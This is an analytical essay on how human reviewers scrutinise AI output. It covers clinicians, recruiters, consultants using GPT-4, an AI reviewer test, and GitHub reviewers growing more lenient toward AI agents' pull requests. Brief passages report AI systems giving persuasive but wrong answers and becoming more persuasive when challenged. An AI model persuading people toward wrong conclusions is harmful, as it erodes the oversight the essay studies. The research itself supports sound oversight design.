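*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies and found less consistent results. Eleven of them examined whether expertise changed how clinicians acted on the AI's advice. In four, experts followed it less often than novices, and in seven there was no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. The review also includes an experiment in which clinicians performed better when they saw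 the AI's recommendation first. This is compatible with the skin study, because extra deference helps when the advice is right.

Physicians who follow AI advice less often don't necessarily judge it better. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where the AI was usually right, professors who initially disagreed with it switched to its answer in 65.8% of cases, compared with about 80% for junior residents and 84% for senior residents. When the professors didn't switch, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases.

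### Whether training protects

Qazi and colleagues showed that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether the training helped, and an untrained group might have done worse.

Other evidence for training is weak. Jackson and colleagues found few studies of what clinicians know about AI, and in those that measured performance, this knowledge either had no effect on performance or worsened it. Parasuraman and Manzey's older review was no more encouraging. Changing physicians' general attitude to AI may not help much. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to a drug, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

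Training might fail because people can't tell when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they noticed that they had changed their minds but not whether their answers had improved.

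## Recruiters given better and worse algorithms

Wrong advice misled many of the physicians in the diagnostic experiments, but those experiments are weaker evidence on whether people check less closely when they know a machine is usually right. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by giving recruiters algorithms of different quality and telling them how accurate each one was.

### Four levels of advice

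Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform, at their usual hourly rates, to screen applicants for a software engineering job. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications one at a time and decided whether to invite each applicant to an interview. Dell'Acqua told them to judge only mathematical ability and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua could mark every decision right or wrong on this narrow criterion, because the applications used data on people whose maths skills an OECD survey had measured. Employers can seldom check real hiring decisions this way.

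Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group worked without AI, and each of the others had a different algorithm. The "bad" algorithm gave the right recommendation for about 75% of applicants, the "good" one was right for about 85%, and the "perfect" one reported the correct answer. The good and bad algorithms came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers wrote algorithms for the same data. The good one was the best of these, and the bad one combined two middling entries.

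Recruiters read a description of their algorithm before starting. The good one had performed "very well", had made "a few mistakes" on close calls and was right in about 85% of cases. The bad one had performed "well", had made "some mistakes" on close calls and was right in about 75%. The perfect one was right in more than 99%.

Recruiters judged the first four applications without an algorithm and the next eight with the one they had been assigned, if any. After each of these twelve, they learned whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, so the main analysis covers 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions.

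| Algorithm | Agreement with its advice | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| Bad (75% accurate) | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| Good (85% accurate) | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

The times and accuracies in the last three rows add each algorithm's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

### Less time, but no clear loss of accuracy

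Recruiters given the good algorithm followed it more often than those given the bad one and spent about 11 fewer seconds on each application, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. Dell'Acqua also counted how often recruiters clicked to open sections of an application. They clicked eight or nine times in every group, and the difference between the good and bad algorithms could easily be chance. So recruiters with the bad algorithm seem to have opened about as much information as the others but spent longer thinking about it.

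However, recruiters with the good algorithm did not review applications noticeably less closely than recruiters with no algorithm. They spent 1.4 seconds less per application, a difference within the margin of error, and clicked about as often. The bad algorithm slowed recruiters down, perhaps because they kept having to reconcile its advice with their own view. The experiment provides little evidence of "falling asleep" if that means checking less than one would when working alone.

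The evidence on accuracy is weaker still. Recruiters with the bad algorithm made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the good one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). The claim that worse advice produced better results depends on a second measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. A correct decision scores from 6 points if the recruiter was not confident at all to 10 if extremely confident, and a wrong one scores from 5 if not confident at all down to 1 if extremely confident, so a group can score higher without making more correct decisions. The group with the bad algorithm averaged about 7.4 and the group with the good one about 7.2, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls.

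The safer conclusion is that most of the better algorithm's extra accuracy did not carry over to recruiters' decisions. The good algorithm was ten points more accurate than the bad one, but the published p-value implies that it improved recruiters' decisions by at most about two points and may have made them slightly worse.

Retellings often go further than the results support. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and says recruiters with the bad algorithm learned its weaknesses and improved. Their accuracy did rise, from about 74% in the first half of the 32 applications to 77% in the second. But recruiters without AI improved about as much, from 71% to 74%, so the gain isn't evidence that recruiters with the bad algorithm had learned its weaknesses. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made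 worse decisions than those with none, but in Dell'Acqua's estimates their decisions were slightly better.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, repeats another of Dell'Acqua's findings, that experienced recruiters benefited more from the worse algorithm. The bad algorithm raised accuracy by 3.1 points among recruiters who said they had considerable experience and by 0.4 points among the rest. The difference is smaller than its standard error, so it is weak evidence about expertise.

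### What the recruiters did with wrong advice

Dell’Acqua reports how often recruiters followed advice, but not how often they followed wrong advice. The published averages allow a rough estimate. A decision is correct if the recruiter follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. Let *w* be the share of advice that is wrong, *F* the share that recruiters follow and *A* the share of decisions that are correct. The miss rate, meaning the share of wrong advice that recruiters follow, is then

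*m* = (*w* + *F* − *A*) / 2*w*.

By this estimate, recruiters missed about 48% of the good algorithm's mistakes and 5% of the bad one's. The 5% is hard to believe, because recruiters who were right 72% of the time on their own would have had to catch 95% of the bad algorithm's mistakes, many of them on close calls. Perhaps the algorithm was wrong more than a quarter of the time on the last 32 applications. It is plausible that recruiters missed a larger share of the good algorithm's mistakes, but the size of the gap deserves little weight.

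Judging from the same averages, recruiters seem to have rejected about 31% of the bad algorithm's correct recommendations and 22% of the good one's. Recruiters who questioned more of the advice therefore also rejected more of the correct advice. Even recruiters with the perfect algorithm, who had read that it was almost always correct, overruled it 15% of the time and were wrong whenever they did.

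This is the main complaint in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins 2024), a critique of the experiment. The good algorithm would have scored 85% on its own, but the recruiters' changes lowered that to 74%. For a pure prediction task like this one, Collins would remove the recruiters rather than try to keep them attentive. This makes sense if accuracy is all that matters, but it doesn't help where the law or a profession requires a person to answer for the decision, or where the reviewer knows something the machine doesn't.

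Collins also points out that the descriptions of the algorithms differed in wording as well as in stated accuracy. "Very well" became "well" and "a few mistakes" became "some mistakes", so recruiters may have reacted to the tone rather than the percentages. The practice rounds were unlikely to correct a false impression, because over eight applications an algorithm that is 85% accurate makes 1.2 mistakes on average and one that is 75% accurate makes 2.

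Collins expected the difference in accuracy not to replicate, but was more hopeful that the differences in time and effort would. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either result. The study is still a working paper from 2022, which is the version the HBS AI Institute cites.

### Steady machines and divided attention

The idea that a dependable machine makes people careless is much older. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some operators, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

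After about 20 minutes, operators whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. The constant condition included steadily poor routines as well as steadily good ones, so the main comparison doesn't show that accuracy breeds complacency, though people often cite the experiment as evidence of this.

The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the operators' only task, and they then caught failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had only one task and still spent less time with the better algorithm, so the two experiments may not show the same thing. Operators with too much to do have to neglect something, but the recruiters may have spent less time because they saw less point in looking when the algorithm was good.

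### Why people miss rare errors

A more accurate machine also makes errors rarer, and rarity alone makes them easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that in later experiments miss rates rose from 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

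Two mechanisms could produce it, and both could affect someone reviewing drafts.

A reviewer may put in less effort by skimming, stopping early or thinking about something else, and so never properly examine the error. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that the time people spent searching before declaring a target absent changed with how common targets were. They use the term "quitting threshold" for the point at which a searcher gives up.

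People can stop paying attention without working any faster. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds had been on the task. The T appeared in half of the displays for some people and in only a tenth for others. People missed the T more often when it was rare, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to say that there was no T. A long review is therefore not necessarily a careful one, which matters for any study that measures effort by time spent.

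A reviewer may read a suspicious sentence carefully, feel some doubt and approve it anyway, because errors are so rare that the doubt is probably unfounded. Wolfe and Van Wert found that people wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rarer, but their ability to tell a target from a distraction (*d′*) did not change.

Signal detection theory shows how large this effect can be in a reviewer whose attention never lapses. If a missed error and a needless objection do equal harm, the reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least 4 times as likely to come from a wrong draft as from a right one when 20% of drafts are wrong, and at least 49 times as likely when 2% are. If the strength of evidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong drafts, a reviewer with a *d′* of 2.3, like reviewer B in the invented example of 2,000 drafts, who uses the best threshold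 each time will miss 29% of wrong drafts at the 20% error rate and 71% at the 2% rate, with no change in attention or ability.

More time may help a reviewer who stops early, but it does little for one who has seen the problem and decided not to mention it. Reviewers probably do both. Dewis and colleagues note that in eye-tracking studies, people often miss rare targets because they never look directly at them, and when they do look, they are more likely to dismiss a rare target than a common one.

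The threshold also seems to depend on feedback. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each attempt whether they were right. After many confirmed "nothing there" answers, they learn to expect nothing. Many professional reviewers never find out what they missed, so this effect could be weaker for them, unless they treat the absence of complaints as confirmation. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Dewis and colleagues' experiment received none and still missed more of the rare targets.

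### More misses and fewer escaped errors

A rising miss rate sounds like a failure of oversight. Yet the number of escaped errors, those still in the work after review, also depends on how many errors there were to begin with:

escaped errors per 100 drafts = 100 × draft error rate × miss rate.

| | Less accurate machine | More accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Draft error rate | 20% | 2% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 70% |
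| Wrong drafts per 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer catches | 14 | 0.6 |
| Escaped errors per 100 drafts | 6 | 1.4 |

The reviewer of the more accurate machine misses more than twice as large a share of the wrong drafts but lets through less than a quarter as many errors. Even a reviewer who approved everything from that machine would let through only 2 wrong drafts in every 100.

When the machine improves only a little, less careful review can let more errors through. If the draft error rate falls from 20% to 15% while the miss rate rises from 30% to 50%, escaped errors increase from 6 to 7.5 per 100. More errors escape whenever the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the draft error rate shrinks. The worse of Dell’Acqua's algorithms was wrong only 1.7 times as often as the better one, so a fairly modest loss of scrutiny could have cancelled the gain.

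The formula treats all errors as equally harmful and leaves out volume. If each error that remains in the better drafts does five times as much harm as an old one, 1.4 of them do more harm than 6 of the old ones. In Naito's example about volume, AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### Telling a harmful loss of scrutiny from a harmless one

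Dell'Acqua simultaneously changed how often the algorithm was wrong, which applicants it was wrong about, and how the instructions described it. A better algorithm may err mainly on hard cases, so reviewers could miss a larger share of its errors even if they looked just as closely.

To isolate scrutiny, an experiment has to vary only the accuracy that reviewers have come to expect, and keep the test drafts, their errors, the time allowed, the workload and the pay the same. One group could review a long run of drafts of which 20% are wrong and another a run of which 2% are wrong, with the same few test drafts scattered through both. The test drafts have to be few because each planted error raises the error rate that reviewers see. Recording which passages reviewers open, and asking them to mark anything they doubted but approved, would help to distinguish reviewers putting in less effort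 from reviewers needing stronger doubts before they reject a draft.

Such a design could show that reviewers look less closely, but not whether that does harm. To measure the harm, an experiment would have to keep the more accurate machine, with its natural errors, and vary only how closely people check it, for instance by paying some of them to read every draft in full. In the example with a 2% draft error rate, lowering the miss rate from 70% back to 30% would cut missed errors from 1.4 to 0.6 per 100 drafts. Checking less closely is harmless if preventing those 0.8 errors is worth less than the extra reading time and needless objections, and that depends on the job.

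## How much checking a more accurate draft deserves

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a reviewer should spend checking a draft by weighing the time checking takes against the time lost to errors that nobody catches. Lijo, an independent researcher, took the mathematics from the theory of search, in which Koopman (1957) worked out how best to distribute limited searching effort. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), Koopman's work underlies the planning of search and rescue at sea. For a reviewer looking for a possible error in a long draft, as for a crew looking for a raft, more searching improves the odds of success, but each extra minute adds less than the one before.

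### When checking pays

The model needs four quantities:

- *q* is the draft error rate.
- *k* is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, if there is one.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error that the reviewer finds.
- *c* is the number of minutes it costs to deal with an error that escapes. It is larger than *R*.

Everything is measured in minutes so that it can be added up. For a medical draft, someone would have to express harm to a patient in minutes, which is probably the hardest step.

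Suppose the reviewer checks for *V* minutes. The model assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to find a remaining error in any minute of checking, so the chance of missing it after *V* minutes is exp(−*V*/*k*). If *k* is 5, a reviewer misses 37% of errors after 5 minutes, 14% after 10 and 5% after 15.

The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is then

*V* + *qR* + *q*(*c* − *R*) × exp(−*V*/*k*).

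The first term is checking time, the second is the cost of repairs if the reviewer found every error, and the third is the extra cost of the errors the reviewer misses.

One more minute of checking always costs a minute. The first minute saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes, because there is an error with probability *q*, the reviewer finds it in that minute with probability of roughly 1/*k*, and finding it saves *c* − *R*. Checking is therefore worth starting only if *q* is greater than

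threshold = *k* / (*c* − *R*).

Later minutes save less, because the reviewer has probably found the error already if there was one. The reviewer should stop when the next minute saves exactly one minute, which happens at

*V* = *k* × ln(*q* / threshold).

### A better machine saves time but lets through as many errors

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but missing it wastes 600 minutes. The threshold is therefore 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas give these results for machines of different quality.

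| Draft error rate | Best checking time | Miss rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 5 |

When the machine's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, just as many errors escape, because the reviewer always stops checking once the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error falls to 0.85%. A more accurate draft reaches that point sooner, which saves the reviewer 15 minutes per draft. Fewer errors escape only once the machine's error rate is below 0.85%, when the reviewer doesn't check at all.

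A reviewer can therefore have a high miss rate without rubber-stamping. With a draft error rate of 1%, a reviewer who makes the best use of their time misses 85% of the errors, and in an experiment would look very much like someone who rubber-stamps. The recruiters who spent less time per application when they had a better algorithm may also have been behaving sensibly, at least in part.

Each tenfold drop in the error rate also saves the reviewer about the same amount of time, as long as the rate stays above the threshold. When *k* is 5, the saving is 11.5 minutes. If escaped errors were harmful enough to put the threshold below 0.1%, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would save as much checking as raising it from 90% to 99%.

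An organisation can reduce escaped errors without waiting for a nearly perfect machine by making errors quicker to find. Halving *k* to 2.5 minutes halves the threshold and therefore the number of escaped errors. At a draft error rate of 10%, it also cuts the best checking time from 12.3 minutes to 7.9.

### When someone else pays for the error

The formula gives the best checking time for someone who bears all of the cost *c*. Often the reviewer bears only part of it, and a patient, client or colleague bears the rest.

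Suppose an escaped error still takes up 600 minutes of people's time, but only 60 of those minutes are the reviewer's. The reviewer's own threshold is then 5/50, or 10%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, it isn't worth this reviewer's time to check any of them, and all 10 errors in every 100 drafts escape, compared with fewer than 1 if the reviewer counted all 600 minutes. Not checking saves the reviewer about 8 minutes per draft but takes up about 49 minutes of other people's time.

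This reviewer already judges the machine's accuracy correctly, so a warning that it makes mistakes would change nothing. Holding reviewers accountable, if it works, is one way to make them bear more of the consequences of the errors they miss.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a broader model, in which a worker can also ignore the AI and do the task by hand. If success matters more to the institution than to the worker, as they assume, a better AI can lower the quality of the work. Someone who is bad at spotting the AI's errors may do the task by hand while the AI is poor, then accept its output unchecked once it improves, even though it is still worse than they are. The switch is abrupt, so a small improvement in the AI could cause a sudden drop in quality.

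### When the reviewer overestimates the machine

A reviewer who bears the full consequences of missed errors can still check too little if they overestimate the machine's accuracy. If 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes only 1% are, they check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and miss 8.5 errors per 100 drafts instead of 0.85.

Counting the repairs they no longer make, this reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft. The extra escaped errors cost about 46 minutes, so the net loss is 33.5. In general, if the reviewer believes that errors are *f* times rarer than they are, and still does some checking, the loss per draft is

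*k* × (*f* − 1 − ln *f*).

Overestimating the error rate loses much less time than underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are spends an extra 11.5 minutes checking but catches more errors, so the net loss is 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate should therefore err towards overestimating it.

### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

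Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report an experiment in which AI made professionals faster and less accurate. Of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants who took part, 373 worked on a business case about a fictitious clothing company and had to recommend which of its three brands the chief executive should invest in.

The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The financial spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and about half an hour of training in using it.

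| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and training | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 47 minutes |

Lijo calculated the break-even times in the last column by dividing the minutes saved per case by the increase in the probability of a wrong answer. For the trained group, that is 11.5/0.245, or 47 minutes. If correcting a wrong recommendation takes longer than that, using GPT-4 took more time than it saved on this task.

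Since the case took 38 minutes by hand, GPT-4 could be worth using only if someone noticed a wrong recommendation almost immediately and redid the work. A company that had already invested in the wrong brand would lose far more than 47 minutes.

A manager might not notice a wrong recommendation either. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the recommendations written with GPT-4 as more coherent and persuasive, even among the wrong ones.

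BCG's *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* reports that many consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong answer at face value, and that many said in informal conversations that they found its reasoning very convincing. Some consultants received training that included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning not to rely on it heavily for such problems. They still did worse than the untrained group, though the difference in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.08).

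But Lijo points out that people who judged GPT-4's accuracy correctly would also have checked little if they had little to lose from a wrong answer. The top 20% of performers were mentioned to their supervisors, while the bottom 5% lost a recognition that counted towards their bonus. Far more than 5% got the case wrong, so most consultants who did still kept the recognition. But the firm didn't reward speed, so consultants had little to gain from hurrying except their own time. An experiment that varied the stakes, or told consultants how often GPT-4 got such cases wrong, could show whether they checked little because they misjudged GPT-4 or because they had little to lose.

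The result also comes from a single case that the researchers picked because the April 2023 version of GPT-4 handled it badly. Other consultants in the experiment used the same model on 18 product-development tasks that suited it, and worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. The business case is evidence of what can happen when the AI is wrong, but not of how often it is wrong.

### A test on an AI reviewer

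Lijo tested part of the theory directly, but on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft was a short financial brief with three figures for each of three companies. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

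In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, the reviewer corrected all 12. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts and missed 9 of the 12 errors, so 22.5% of the briefs went out wrong. Under the instructions' scoring, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes per draft to missed errors.

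Telling the AI reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing.

The reviewer was a single AI model whose instructions spelled out the costs, so these results are not evidence about people. At a 3% error rate, those costs made skipping the check the right decision. The test does show that a misstated error rate can undermine an AI reviewer that follows its instructions, which matters to companies that use one AI to check another.

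Even this reviewer did not follow the formula closely. The formula predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate. In a separate set of reviews where the reviewer knew the true error rate, it nearly always checked either nothing or everything, and switched to checking everything at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. The reviews also differed from the model in that a full check caught every error, because nine lookups covered the whole brief. In the model, some errors escape however long the reviewer looks.

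### Assumptions that could fail

The model assumes that reviewers know the draft error rate, but most of them probably don't. In the survey behind *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), many respondents wanted to learn more about AI's accuracy, including one who wrote that they would like to know how often it is wrong.

A single error rate can also be misleading. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran six kinds of financial document work through four language models. The models extracted fixed fields from fund documents perfectly but got only about 80% of the answers right when reconciling accounts. Suppose that half of a reviewer's drafts have an error rate of 0.1% and the other half 19.9%, for an average of 10%. With the costs in Lijo's example, a reviewer who can't tell the two kinds apart should spend 12.3 minutes on each draft. A reviewer who can should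 skip the first kind and spend 15.8 minutes on each draft of the second. The second reviewer spends an average of 7.9 minutes per draft and lets through a little over half as many errors as the first.

Reviewers need a way to tell which drafts are risky. Ahuja found that when the models had to cite sources and state their confidence, a reviewer could skip about half of the output and usually keep the remaining errors within 1%. But when the models summarised real company filings, their stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

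Errors may take longer to find as the machine improves, because the remaining ones may be the subtle ones. If a new machine cuts the draft error rate from 10% to 2%, but its errors take 10 minutes to find instead of 5, the threshold doubles to 1.7%. Twice as many errors then escape, even though the reviewer is still making the best use of their time.

The assumption that errors are equally likely to turn up in any minute of checking is also doubtful. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961), De Guenin considered it fairly realistic for many military searches but not for others. A physician who doesn't recognise the signs of a blood clot won't find the missing warning by rereading the draft. Asking the AI may not help either. Hila Lifshitz, who has studied how professionals question GPT-4, says in an MIT Sloan article that such systems become more persuasive when challenged.

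Lijo found that the exact formulas fail if detection follows a different curve. The best checking time then no longer depends on the logarithm of the error rate, and the number of escaped errors is no longer constant. But for any curve, overestimating the machine's accuracy never leads to more checking or fewer escaped errors.

People may also respond to error rates and stakes differently from the reviewer in the model. In the formula, making errors ten times rarer has the same effect as making each catch a tenth as valuable. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check AI answers. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that a target's frequency affected people's searching more than the reward for finding it when the two conflicted. If reviewers behave the same way, they will check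 too little for errors that are rare but very harmful.

More time may not help reviewers much, either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which forcing people to respond more slowly did not improve their detection of rare targets.

The model also assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that reviewers never raise needless objections. Including needless objections would reduce the net benefit of checking, and so the amount worth doing.

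### How many clean drafts are enough to stop checking

Reviewers can stop checking when the draft error rate is below the threshold, but someone has to establish that it is. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule. If the error rate is exactly at the threshold, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drafts are all free of errors is (1 − threshold)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, this chance must be no more than 5%, which requires approximately

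*n* = 3 / threshold.

To show that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, auditors must thoroughly check 352 drafts and find no errors. If they find one error, they need about 560 drafts in total. If a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes instead of 600, they need about 3,600 drafts with no errors.

The checked drafts must also be of the same kind as those that will go unchecked. An updated model may have a different error rate, so a cautious organisation would restart the count after an update.

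The rule protects against dropping checks too early, but machines that are good enough often fail it. A machine with a true error rate of 0.5%, well below the threshold, has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 70%.

Ordinary approvals don't count as clean audits, because reviewers miss errors. An auditor who misses half the errors needs about twice as many clean drafts to support the same conclusion as one who catches them all. Physicians in the messaging experiment missed about two thirds of the serious errors, so 352 drafts that such reviewers had approved without changes would be far too few to show that the machine no longer needs checking.

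## Programmers approving code written by AI agents

Experiments seldom follow reviewers for more than a few sessions, but programmers leave a public record of their reviews that runs for months. On GitHub, a website where people develop software together, people propose changes to a project by opening a pull request, which someone usually approves before the changes become part of the project. GitHub records who made each approval, objection and comment, and when. AI coding agents began opening pull requests in large numbers in 2025, so researchers can now look for habituation, in which a reviewer checks work less carefully as they gain experience with the agents.

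### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed reviews of pull requests that five AI agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin, opened between January and July 2025. They compared the earlier and later reviews of each of the 400 people who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, a total of 11,429 reviews.

| Measure | Comparison | Earlier | Later |
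|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | First half and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the change | First tenth and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | First tenth and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | First tenth and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review | First half and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

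The two increases in approvals measure the same trend, but comparing the halves gives a smaller figure because each half includes many reviews from the middle of the period. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

An approval rate of 30% means that the other 70% of GitHub reviews either requested changes or only commented. About 60% of people's earliest reviews only commented. One pull request can also receive several reviews. Someone who used to comment twice before approving, and now comments once, has raised their approval rate from 33% to 50% while approving the same pull requests. Part of the increase may therefore reflect shorter discussions.

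The gap between the first and last tenths is probably a little inflated too. The typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so their first tenth is one or two reviews, probably from the start of a discussion. Their last tenth is more likely to come from the end of one, when people approve. But the approval rate rose from 27.1% in the second tenth to 38.6% in the ninth, so the timing of reviews within discussions can't explain most of the trend.

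### What the controls rule out

Yu and colleagues checked whether approvals rose because of changes over time, such as the release of a better version of an agent. For each reviewer, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the date and the number of reviews that person had already done. The number of earlier reviews predicted approval, while the date hardly did. This evidence is limited because a person's later reviews always have later dates, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two effects reliably.

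The median number of lines in a pull request also stayed flat over the seven months, which rules out smaller changes as an explanation. But the size of a change is weak evidence of its quality.

A more useful comparison is with the 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests that Yu and colleagues collected from the same projects. In January 2025, 30.7% of reviews of agents' code were approvals, compared with 37.8% for human-written code. By June, the share was about ten points higher for agents' code, partly because the figure for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up based on the same reviews, instead describes approvals of human-written code as showing no clear trend. On either account, reviewers did not become more lenient towards human-written code.

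The increase was clear only for Copilot, with approvals of its code rising by 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The changes for Devin (+3.8), Codex (+1.8) and Cursor (−1.4) could all be due to chance. Copilot had by far the most reviewers, so the other samples may be too small to show a clear change.

Among people who reviewed code from more than one agent, approvals rose by 9 to 10 points for Copilot, Codex and Devin alike. This suggests that the reviewers had changed, and not just one agent's code. But the comparison rests on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and all four agents received updates during 2025, which could also explain the rise if the updates improved their code.

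### Justified trust, backlog or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, in which case their growing trust was justified. They may have approved changes to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have got used to approving and stopped looking carefully.

The backlog explanation has little direct support. Reviews did come later, but most of the 13.5 hours was presumably waiting, and the length of the wait was almost unrelated to whether the reviewer approved. Nobody measured active review time. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers spent less time inspecting code, but they infer this from the drop in comments.

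Yu and colleagues favour habituation over growing trust as the explanation for the rise in approvals. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose approval rate was stable commented as much as before. If reviewers had only become more trusting, the researchers argue, they would have approved more code but inspected it just as thoroughly.

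That argument doesn't work, because justified trust should also reduce inspection. In Lijo's model of checking time, a reviewer who learns that drafts contain fewer errors should spend less time on each one. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong has little to write.

The rise in approvals may largely explain the drop in comments. If approvals carried no comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the share of approvals in the first tenth would give 1.01 comments per review, as observed, and the share in the last tenth would give 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. Some approvals do come with comments, so the rise in approvals probably explains less of the drop than this calculation suggests, but the two trends are not independent evidence.

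To choose between the explanations, researchers would need to know whether the agents' code got better, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality over time. Imagine a reviewer who approves in 50% of reviews of sound code and 10% of reviews of faulty code. If half of the code is faulty, the approval rate is 30%. It could rise to 37% in two ways:

- The faulty share falls from a half to a third, and the reviewer is as careful as before.
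- The code stays the same, and the reviewer now approves 24% of the faulty code instead of 10%.

The approval rate would be the same whether the code had improved or programmers were approving more than twice as much faulty code, which would be a serious loss of oversight.

Independent programmers could help settle the question by re-reviewing a random sample of early and late pull requests without knowing their dates. Counting how many approved changes later needed fixing would take less work, but bugs in early and late changes must have had the same amount of time to surface.

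### The comments reviewers still wrote

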